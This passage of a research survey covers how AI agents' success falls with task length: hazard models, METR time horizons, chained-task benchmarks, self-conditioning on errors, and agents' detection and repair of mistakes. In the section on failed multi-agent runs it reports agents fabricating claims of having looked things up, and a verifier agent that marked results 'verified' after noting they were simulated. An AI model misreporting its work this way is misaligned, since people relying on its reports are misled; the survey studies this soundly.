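| Curve | Success at $H/10$ | Success at $2H$ | Success at $10H$ | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93% | 25% | 0.1% | 9 minutes |
| Weibull, $k=0.6$ | 84% | 35% | 6% | 31 seconds |
| Logistic, $\beta=1$ | 91% | 33% | 9% | 6 minutes |

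If the Weibull curve is right, the half-life formula underestimates success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and overestimates it on shorter ones. People who delegate work mostly care about the shorter tasks, since few would hand over a task with a 50% chance of failure.

The three curves disagree most about very high success rates. Ord reports that, in fits to the real data, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic, yet the logistic fits only slightly better. He leans towards the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before seeing the data, and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. The choice of curve also changes forecasts of progress. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon under a constant hazard, and about three years after it under a Weibull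 curve with a $k$ of 0.6.

More runs of the existing tasks wouldn't be enough to measure a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### How much of the decline comes from the data

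Claude Opus 4.6's results departed much further from a constant hazard than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did. Its 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it a third. Barry's March 2026 analysis suggests that part of this gap is an artefact.

One cause of a shallow success curve is occasional failure on very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a person a few seconds. If a model passes only 90% of tasks for which the curve predicts 99.9%, the fitting procedure penalizes this mismatch heavily and can reduce it only by making the whole curve shallower. That raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Barry showed this by replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although the altered record is strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost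 doubled, to more than 2 hours.

Failures on easy tasks should also lower the Weibull $k$. Suppose an agent fails 1% of tasks of any length because it misreads the instructions or a tool breaks at the start. These failures add a lot to the apparent hazard of a one-minute task but very little to that of a ten-hour task. A fitted Weibull curve would therefore have a falling hazard even if the risk from the work itself stayed constant.

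Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. Barry estimates that four out of five individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four out of five expert estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks labelled as ten hours take three, and agents pass them more often than they would pass a true ten-hour task. Others take much longer than labelled, and agents fail them more often than expected. Both kinds of error make success fall less steeply with labelled length than with true length.

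Barry estimated the size of this effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, this lowered METR's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain, and Barry couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

With a Weibull curve, the same correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. As a rough check on $k$, the ratio between the two horizons implies a value of about 0.5 before the correction and 0.66 after it. Errors in the task lengths may therefore account for some of the apparent decline in hazard, but on these figures much of it would remain.

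Barry also fitted the curve in about ten other ways, including several that assume no formula and just smooth the observed success rates. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare their accuracy, Barry held out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the others. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. This agrees with Ord's observation that $k$ has hardly changed as models improved, and it means that a model's own slope is too noisy to be much use in forecasting. The Weibull curve predicted about as well as METR's usual one.

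The choice of tasks affects a measured horizon more than the choice of curve does, and often doubles or halves it. When Barry removed the tasks that METR had made public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. It also fits four models of how horizons grow over time, which match METR's past data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

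### Why a falling hazard need not mean safer runs

METR's data record one result for each run, pass or fail, and one length for each task. They contain nothing about the middle of a run, so a falling hazard in these data is inferred by comparing shorter tasks with longer ones. The title of Ord's second essay describes hazards that decline "as a task goes on", but the data don't measure this directly.

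Such a comparison can show a falling hazard even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length, and an agent has a constant 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a constant 30% chance for each hour of a hard one. It passes 60% of the one-hour tasks, the average of 90% and 30%. It passes 81% of the easy two-hour tasks and 9% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. Dividing 45% by 60% gives a survival rate of 75% for the second hour, up from 60% for the first. The same calculation gives 84% for the third hour.

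The improvement comes entirely from which tasks are left. Of 100 runs on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones, 90 easy and 30 hard runs get through the first hour, so easy tasks make up three quarters of the remaining runs, compared with half at the start. On any particular task, an agent that reaches the third hour is as likely to fail during it as it was during the first.

Ord described this possibility in a footnote to the original half-life paper, before Hamilton's analysis, noting that every task could have a constant hazard without this being visible in the total. Any Weibull curve with a $k$ below 1 is an average of constant-hazard curves. So is METR's logistic curve when $\beta$ is 1, which is the curve that results if hazards vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution. A pooled curve of this kind therefore cannot show that the hazard falls within a run.

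METR's results also show that tasks of similar length differ widely in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had offered an even chance, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result about 3% of the time. The exponential mixture would have produced such agreement on about two tasks in seven, still well below the roughly two thirds observed. Differences between tasks are easily large enough to produce a pooled curve with a falling hazard.

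This limits how useful a time horizon is for forecasting a run. A forecaster who knew only GPT-5's horizon would give each of these tasks about a 50% chance of success and get a Brier score of 0.25. Knowing the agent's success rate on each task would improve the score to about 0.08 or better, because on two thirds of the tasks the agent either always succeeded or always failed. An agent that could recognise which tasks it can do could therefore remove most of the uncertainty that the horizon leaves before the run begins.

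*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that represents differences between tasks directly. The model starts from the exact chain rule, which makes the negative logarithm of the chance of success a sum with one term per step. It assumes that this sum grows as a power of task length, with separate terms for the agent and the task. An exponent of 1 corresponds to a constant hazard. When one Weibull curve covers all the tasks, differences in difficulty show up as a lower exponent, which this model can avoid because each task has its own term.

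### Human hours, agent steps and difficulty

A falling hazard per human hour is also compatible with a constant hazard per step. METR notes that agents often write code in one go that a person would build up gradually. If a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent only four times as many steps, a constant hazard per step produces a Weibull curve with a $k$ of 0.6. The time-horizon curves can't show whether the hazard per step is constant, because they relate success to human time, not the number of steps.

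Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a 30-minute task were ten three-minute tasks in a row, each with the same chance of failure, success would drop sharply between three and 30 minutes.

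The relation between time and difficulty also varies with the kind of work. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, while those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance programming jobs whose prices should roughly reflect the hours of work. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and Kwa doesn't know why.

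Even within software, METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in more than length. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could solve them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent may fail such a task because it had more chances to make a mistake, or because it met a problem it could not solve. To separate these causes, researchers have to make a task longer while keeping the difficulty of each step fixed.

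## Chained tasks that separate length from difficulty

Researchers can keep difficulty fixed by building a long task from short ones that the agent also attempts separately. They can then use its success rates on the short tasks to predict how often it should complete the whole chain, and compare that prediction with its actual completion rate. A shortfall is sometimes called a "compositionality gap", a term that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces to 2023 work by Press and colleagues.

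### Predicting a chain from its pieces

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a protocol for this comparison. Suppose a coding agent has to make four repairs, and it succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it starts from a clean copy of the program. Multiplying the rates gives a 41% chance that it completes all four in one run. If it does complete them 41% of the time, the long task is harder only because it has more places to fail. If it manages 10%, something about doing the repairs in a row probably made them harder. Peng and colleagues express the difference as a "horizon residual":

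$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

In this example $\Gamma$ is 1.41. It would be zero if the result matched the prediction, and negative if the agent did better than predicted.

The prediction uses success rates measured from checkpoints, which are saved states with the earlier stages already complete. Let $q_i$ be the agent's success rate at stage $i$ when it starts from that stage's checkpoint. In an ordinary run, the agent reaches stage $i$ with its own earlier work and its whole history. Let $r_i$ be its success rate at stage $i$ in ordinary runs where every earlier stage succeeded. The residual is the sum of $\ln(q_i/r_i)$ over all stages. A large term for stage three means the agent succeeded much less often there in ordinary runs than from the checkpoint, though the cause may be a poor design decision at stage one.

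Peng and colleagues distinguish three reasons why success falls as tasks get longer:

| Reason | What changes | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Each stage is as hard as before, but more of them have to succeed | Measure each stage separately and multiply the rates |
| Harder stages | Longer tasks contain more ambiguous or specialised work, or work that is harder to check | Match the difficulty of the stages in short and long tasks |
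| Dependence on history | Earlier text, changes to the files or past errors make later stages harder | Rerun the task with the history kept, reset, condensed or repaired |

The product already allows for compounding, so a gap points to one of the other two reasons or to a flaw in the comparison. Observation alone isn't enough to tell which. In SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 project-sized programming tasks, agents passed none of the 71 runs in which they condensed their history partway through, compared with 8.9% of the other runs. Condensing may have removed information the agents needed, or only runs that were already going badly may have grown long enough to need it.

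Multiplying stage success rates that have been averaged across tasks can give a wrong prediction of how often an agent completes whole tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at every stage of easy four-stage tasks and at 60% of the stages of hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its average stage success rate is 80%, which predicts that it will complete 41% of tasks. But it completes all the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 56% overall, even though chaining the stages doesn't change its success rate at any of them. Peng and colleagues therefore multiply the rates within each task before averaging across tasks.

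The checkpoints can distort the comparison too. A checkpoint may reveal which part of the program to work on, which the agent would have to find out for itself in an ordinary run. Separate attempts may also give the agent a larger total budget of time and tool calls. Two reasonable sets of checkpoints could give residuals of opposite sign, in which case Peng and colleagues would draw no firm conclusion.

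*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) defines a task's length as the fewest effective actions that could complete it, so an agent that takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at something simple isn't doing a long task. Its benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks either by inserting more necessary subtasks ("depth") or by combining independent tasks into one job ("breadth"). The agent has to build on its earlier results only in the depth version.

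### Chains of bugs and desktop chores

ChainSWE provides some evidence that history matters. The benchmark has 100 chains containing 304 bugs from 54 software projects. Peng and colleagues report that agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Compounding can't explain this drop, because the figures count each bug separately.

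The drop still doesn't show that agents complete fewer whole chains than the product predicts. If an agent fails to fix the first bug and its broken code makes it fail the second, the chain had already failed at the first. Agents complete fewer chains than the product predicts only if changes that passed their tests also make later bugs harder to fix, for instance by leaving the code hard to extend. The average over all bugs doesn't separate these two effects.

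SWE-Milestone, which has 98 programming milestones in seven projects, shows an even larger drop. Agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted milestones separately, but the best score for continuous work on one codebase was 38%. Peng and colleagues point out that this isn't a comparison with the product of the separate scores either, because nobody has multiplied them along each path of dependent milestones.

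*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) built 347 chains of two to four desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, and counted a chain as complete only if every task in it succeeded. None of the four agents tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, completed more than 31% of the chains. The researchers didn't run the same tasks separately in the same set-up, so this figure can't be compared with a rate predicted from single-task results. Published OSWorld scores are a poor substitute for those results because the chains use only 189 of the 361 eligible tasks, and tasks that leave the desktop in an unusable state rarely fit into a chain.

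Siu and colleagues varied how the agent received the tasks, giving it either all of them in a single prompt or one at a time. The total budget was the same in both versions, at 75 steps per task. Three of the four agents completed more chains when the tasks came one at a time. Part of the improvement may come from the grading. When tasks come one at a time, the graders check each one as soon as the agent finishes it, so they miss any damage the agent later does to that work. With a single prompt, they check everything at the end.

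### APIFlow-Bench and the failure of the product

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did far better on long chains than the product predicted. Its tasks involve APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data and actions from one another. A typical task opens with a support ticket about a nightly data transfer that fails because an access token has expired. The agent has to refresh the token, find the correct source and report a reading with its reference number. To pass, it must leave the system in the right state and give the right final answer.

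The benchmark has 13 simulated environments, or "worlds", 11 of which have a full storyline of 20 subtasks. Each subtask starts from the state the previous one left. The subtasks appear both as 241 single tasks and in 226 chains of different lengths. Nineteen models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attempted each of the 467 tasks five times.

The models passed 92.9% of their runs on single subtasks and 74.4% on the 20-subtask chains of nine worlds. No model ever passed the 20-subtask chain in either of the other two full-length worlds, and including these lowers the chain pass rate to 60.9%. Both of those chains have a solution that passes, but the grader checks some steps that the instructions leave out. Wan and colleagues don't decide whether the chains are unfair or just very hard.

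For the nine clean worlds, multiplying each model's success rates on the single subtasks gave a prediction of 41.4%, 33 percentage points below the observed 74.4%. The residual is about −0.59. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84%, so the gap grew with chain length.

GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of its runs on single subtasks. Raising that rate to the 20th power predicts a pass rate of about 35% on 20-subtask chains, but the model passed 72.7% of those runs. That figure includes two worlds that no model passed, and in the other nine worlds GPT-5.5 passed 88.9%.

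These results rule out the product as a forecast for this benchmark, but they are much weaker evidence about how errors combine. The grader checks only the final subtask and the earlier ones that a later result depends on, so a 20-subtask chain doesn't require 20 successes. Passing runs on the clean chains used a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. If about seven typical subtasks had to succeed in each chain, independent errors would give the observed 74.4%.

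Wan and colleagues acknowledge the selective grading and add another explanation: a model that copes with the early subtasks of a world tends to cope with the later ones, which would raise its chance of completing a chain. But their repeated runs suggest that this correlation isn't the whole explanation. The leading models passed roughly 88% of their runs, and the share of tasks they passed in all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average pass rate. If every attempt had an independent 88% chance, they would have passed all five on only 53% of the tasks. So most of their failures come from particular tasks that they nearly always fail. If a chain contains such a subtask and the model passes anyway, the most likely reason is that the chain didn't require it.

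Most of the failures also come from two chains. Of the 219 failed runs on clean 20-subtask chains, 169 (77%) reached the correct state and failed only because of the final answer. Wan and colleagues interpret this as agents doing the work and then losing track of the task when they give the answer, but 167 of the 169 came from two worlds, where the models passed 4.2% and 17.9% of their runs. These figures imply a pass rate of about 92% in the other seven clean worlds, practically the same as on single subtasks. The fall from 93% to 74% therefore comes almost entirely from two chains with a difficult final answer. Knowing which chain an agent faces would help a forecaster far more than knowing that it has 20 subtasks.

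### Errors in the history and self-conditioning

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler task in which every turn matters. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of a set of five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets one word and has to reply with the running total, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. Sinha and colleagues mark a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

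The experiments used Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion, without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point, but these models became less accurate as the runs went on.

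The fall in accuracy could come from the longer context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the history had no errors, so length alone caused part of the fall. More errors in the history lowered accuracy further, an effect called self-conditioning. The researchers suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, because a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

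Larger models overcame the effect of length, but not the effect of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier replies were correct, but their accuracy still dropped as the share of wrong replies in the history rose.

Reasoning before each answer had a much stronger effect. With it, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Their written reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Reasoning also let models do more additions in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't do more than six without it, whereas with it GPT-5 could do 2,176 at 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Removing old turns from the context helped models that didn't reason, though this is safe only because the task depends on just the latest total.

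Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a shopping simulation) and 48% on ALFWorld had causes resembling self-conditioning. These figures are rough. An agent may repeat a mistake because the difficulty that caused it is still there, and one can't tell from notes on failed runs whether a cleaner history would have helped.

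### Later tests with wrong answers in the context

Later experiments qualify the result that reasoning cures self-conditioning. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two incorrect solutions, told them to check each solution, and asked for a new one. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell by around 10 to 20 percentage points for most open models. On ten problems from a 2024 contest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped from 65% to 41% with one wrong solution and to 30% with two. Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy.

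Accuracy fell much less for stronger models. On the same ten problems, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 88.8% to 88.1% and left Gemini 3 Pro's at 98.8%, but GPT-5 lost six points on another set of 21 problems.

Sinha and colleagues had found that Qwen3 models were immune to past errors when they reasoned, so the type of error probably matters. In the running-total task, past errors were bare numbers and each turn brought a new word, whereas Cheng and colleagues showed the models a complete wrong solution to the problem they had to solve. On an arithmetic puzzle, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong ones than solutions written from scratch were. A coding agent that has just explained and written a faulty patch is in a similar position, although many of the wrong solutions in this experiment came from other models.

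*AhaPro* (2026) reports related behaviour in two newer models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max, on picture puzzles. When the researchers interrupted a model that had settled on a wrong answer and deleted its earlier reasoning, it kept that answer less often, by 31.7 percentage points for Plus and 38.6 for Max. But it found the right answer only slightly more often, and deleting the reasoning led to more errors where the model had been right. The comparison covered only 60 wrong answers for Plus and 44 for Max.

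Errors can also become more frequent when there are no earlier errors to imitate. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) counted failures only at steps with an error-free history, in runs of up to 400 steps. On one part of the task, the error rate at these steps rose from about 0.1% before step 200 to more than 1% after it, on each of two machines. This result is only suggestive, because the figures after step 200 are based on five errors per machine and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data.

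### One unusual tool call and the next

Agents with tools also deviate in streaks. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, using software such as calendars, online shops and spreadsheets. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families, and classed a call to any other tool as "off-path".

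Lee used only cases where the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task, to remove differences in ability and difficulty. These gave 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls. The baseline chance of an off-path call was 18.1%, and it rose by 22.7 percentage points after an off-path call. Lee made the comparison within runs, so the rise doesn't just reflect a few runs that were off-path throughout. In one failed run, the agent had to create a milestone in a software project. It matched a successful run for five steps, then fetched a web page in the wrong format and made 32 more off-path calls without writing the required file.

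Lee describes this pattern as self-reinforcing drift, in which each departure changes what the agent knows and makes another departure more likely. But an off-path call isn't necessarily an error. An agent on a valid alternative route that needs several uncommon tools in a row would produce the same pattern. The rise was almost as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7), so most of it seems to have little to do with failure. To show that one deviation causes the next, researchers would have to insert deviations, as Sinha and colleagues inserted errors.

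### More failures than the product, or fewer

Self-conditioning begins only after a run's first error, so it can't make long runs more likely to contain a mistake than the product predicts. It therefore can't explain why more than half of Qwen3-32B's runs contained one by turn 15.

As in other long runs, multiplying success rates from the opening turns would predict too few failures here, while multiplying rates averaged over the whole run would tend to predict too many.

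Lee's streaks also make clean runs more likely. If the chance of an off-path call is 18.1% after an on-path call and 40.8% after an off-path one, about 23% of calls are off-path, and about 1.7% of 20-call runs have none. If the same share of off-path calls were scattered at random, only 0.5% of runs would have none. A product of per-call rates would therefore overestimate how many runs leave the path. We can infer little from it about how many runs fail, since successful runs contain off-path calls too.

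When agents can repair errors, streaks can do more harm than scattered mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 runs of 100 steps with a 1% error rate, suppose the agent can repair up to three errors per run. About two runs exceed that limit if errors are independent, and about 18 do if errors come in bursts of five. Without repair, bursts cause fewer runs to fail because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs. Self-conditioning therefore matters most for agents that can recover from a few mistakes but not from many.

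## Whether agents notice and repair their own errors

The damage an error does depends on whether the agent repairs it in time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run as being in one of three states. A clean run contains no unrepaired error. A contaminated run contains an error that the agent can still repair, such as a faulty edit it hasn't yet submitted. A failed run is beyond repair. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability $r$, fails with probability $b$, and otherwise stays contaminated.

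### What repair is worth

After a while, the mix of clean and contaminated runs among the survivors settles down, and the same share $\mu$ of them fails at every step. This share is the smaller solution of

$$\mu^2 - (q+r+b)\,\mu + qb = 0$$

When $q$ is small, $\mu$ is close to $q \times b/(r+b)$, which is the rate of new errors multiplied by the share that become fatal before the agent repairs them. The table shows the effect of changing only the repair rate when $q$ is 0.02 and $b$ is 0.1. The half-life is counted in steps, not in human working time.

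| Repair rate $r$ | Errors repaired in time | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 34 steps |
| 0.1 | 50% | 73 steps |
| 0.4 | 80% | 179 steps |

An agent that never repaired its errors would have to halve its error rate to reach a half-life of 69 steps, so repairing half of the errors in time extends the half-life slightly more than making half as many. Repairing 80% of them extends it about as much as making a fifth as many.

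A run can also survive with an error still in it. With $q = 0.03$, $b = 0.05$ and no repair, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps, but more than half of those contain an error, which stays in the work if the agent submits it at that point.

The repair rate $r$ combines the chance of noticing an error with the chance of fixing it. An agent that fixes every error it notices, but has a 10% chance of noticing one at each step, has an $r$ of 0.1. The chance of noticing varies greatly between errors. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) therefore gives its model two repair rates, one for malformed tool calls, which the system rejects, and one for well-formed calls that do the wrong thing but run without raising an error.

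An average repair rate can be misleading when some errors produce a message and others are silent. Suppose that half of the errors produce a message and have a repair rate of 0.8, while the agent never repairs the other half, which are silent. The average is still 0.4, but the half-life drops from 179 steps to 63. Improving the response to error messages would barely help this agent, since it already repairs about nine in ten of those errors in time.

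*MarkovSim* (2026) gives a small example from an agent that builds computer simulations and checks each step before moving on. The agent later detected eight faults that had passed the check on their own step, and it repaired seven of them. Two runs failed. One contained a second fault that the agent never detected, and in the other, a late repair damaged the model the agent had built.

### Ignored evidence in failed runs

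A November 2026 study from the group that developed the three-state model covered 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task. Most tasks were questions that required web research. The researchers traced each failure to the earliest error whose consequences reached the end of the run. The median error occurred 18% of the way through. Wrong decisions made with adequate information were the largest group, at 42%. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a false claim to have looked something up.

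In 68 of the runs (72%), the agents received evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input but didn't act on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

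An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by making a new plan or trying again. No response fully removed the faulty state. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind the problem, so the agent repeated the same loop in another form. The researchers judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and a restored agent would have repeated it.

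These figures are weak evidence of how often agents repair errors in general. Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and the researchers have not measured how well human annotators would agree with it. In the 88 runs with an earlier human label, Claude's choice of step was within one step of that label 59% of the time. A larger problem is that the sample contains only failed runs, and the annotator recorded only errors whose consequences reached the failure, so an error that the agents had fully repaired could not appear as the cause. The absence of successful repairs is therefore mostly a result of the study's design. In several runs, the agents had repaired an earlier error before a different one caused the failure.

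### What happens when successful runs are included

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 610 successful and 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, with three agent programs. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people checked each failed run and settled its labels.

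In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. In failed runs, Zhao and colleagues placed the median decisive error at step 7 of a 27-step run. By about step 12, half of these runs had passed the point after which no recovery occurred, and the first visible sign of failure came at around step 16.

In one run, an agent using GPT-5 tried to switch to its project folder. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It built a whole website in the wrong folder and discovered the problem at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the project.

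Agents had a median of one step after the decisive error in which to repair it. In 39% of failed runs they had none, but 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps. The annotators defined the point of no return by what the agent went on to do, so a better agent might have recovered after that point.

Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but they did so before the point of no return in only 37% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on acting on signals than on receiving them. But timing may explain part of the gap, because successful runs have no point of no return, while in many failed runs the first signal came after it, when the agent could no longer recover.

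Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed ones took 12. After the point of no return, the agents gave up quickly in only 18% of failed runs. In 24% of failed runs, they mostly repaired the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the wasted steps.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs and found that agents solved the task 30.5% of the time after making a first mistake. In 38.5% of these runs, the agent's written reasoning never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in about one run in seven. The researchers call these results directional because they come from smaller samples than their other findings, and language models, not people, judged whether an agent had noticed.

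The 71% from Zhao and colleagues is the share of successful runs that contained an error, while the 30.5% is the success rate among runs that contained an error, so the two figures don't conflict. In the data from Zhao and colleagues, about 433 successful runs and all 1,184 failed runs contained an error. About 27% of the runs with an error therefore succeeded, which is close to the 30.5%. This isn't independent confirmation, because both teams took many of their runs from the same public collection.

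Recovery rates differed greatly between kinds of task. On software repairs from SWE-bench, Rahman and colleagues found that agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks. On terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since tests can expose an error that the agent's own reasoning missed and confirm the repair. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. The overall rate of 30.5% mostly reflects the terminal tasks, which made up nearly three quarters of the runs.

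The three-state model doesn't describe every failure. In about 43% of the failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found a gradual build-up of weak decisions rather than a single decisive mistake. A correct step also doesn't show that the run is free of errors. In 84% of failed runs, the last step was correct by the annotators' standard. An agent might, for example, write a good web page but save it in the wrong folder.

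Errors sometimes occur later than these studies suggest. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) puts the first error about a third of the way through a run. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that many agents went wrong at the first step when answering research questions. In simulated customer service, agents tended to go wrong later, often by breaking a company policy or misreading a new request from the customer.

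### How well models judge single steps

Fan and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise a bad step when asked directly. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models, ranging from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5. They marked each step as correct, neutral or wrong. Neutral steps included reasonable exploration that led nowhere. Every step that depended on an earlier error also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it. Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

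Twenty models then labelled the same steps. Step accuracy is the share of labels that matched the experts'. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the model and the experts marked the same first wrong step, or neither marked any step wrong.

| Model | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
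| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 70.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 40.2% |

The step accuracies are less impressive than they look, because most steps in the benchmark are correct. Based on the benchmark's published statistics, a judge that marked every step correct would score roughly 58% overall. On one of the four task sets, which tests calls to software functions, it would score about 77%, higher than GPT-5.2's 71.6%.

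Fan and colleagues found that the best proprietary model and the best open model both labeled too many steps correct, and the open model did so more. Neutral steps were the hardest to judge, since the value of a search often becomes clear only when the agent uses the result.

Accuracy fell on the longest quarter of runs in each set of tasks. Depending on the model, step accuracy dropped by 4 to 13 percentage points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22. Length may not be the only reason, since the longest runs probably also contained more errors to miss. In three of the four sets, failed runs were longer than successful ones.

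Rahman and colleagues used longer runs, averaging about 30 steps in software and terminal work, and models did worse on them. They asked six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best result was 26.8% on software repairs, 32.3% on terminal tasks and 63.2% on bioinformatics runs, which averaged ten steps. The models were often close, and on software repairs GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake 49% of the time.

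Rahman and colleagues describe deciding whether a run failed at all as far easier than finding the mistake, but the base rates account for much of the apparent success. They report F1, a score that combines the share of failed runs the judge caught with the share of its warnings that were right. A judge that flagged every run as a failure would do almost as well as the best model on two of the three kinds of task:

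| Task | Runs that failed | Best model's F1 | F1 from flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 51% | 70% | 68% |
| Terminal tasks | 75% | 88% | 86% |
| Bioinformatics | 37% | 80% | 54% |

The models also made opposite kinds of mistake. On software repairs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs, but only 61% of the runs it flagged had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged just 32% of the failed runs, and 66% of the runs it flagged had failed.

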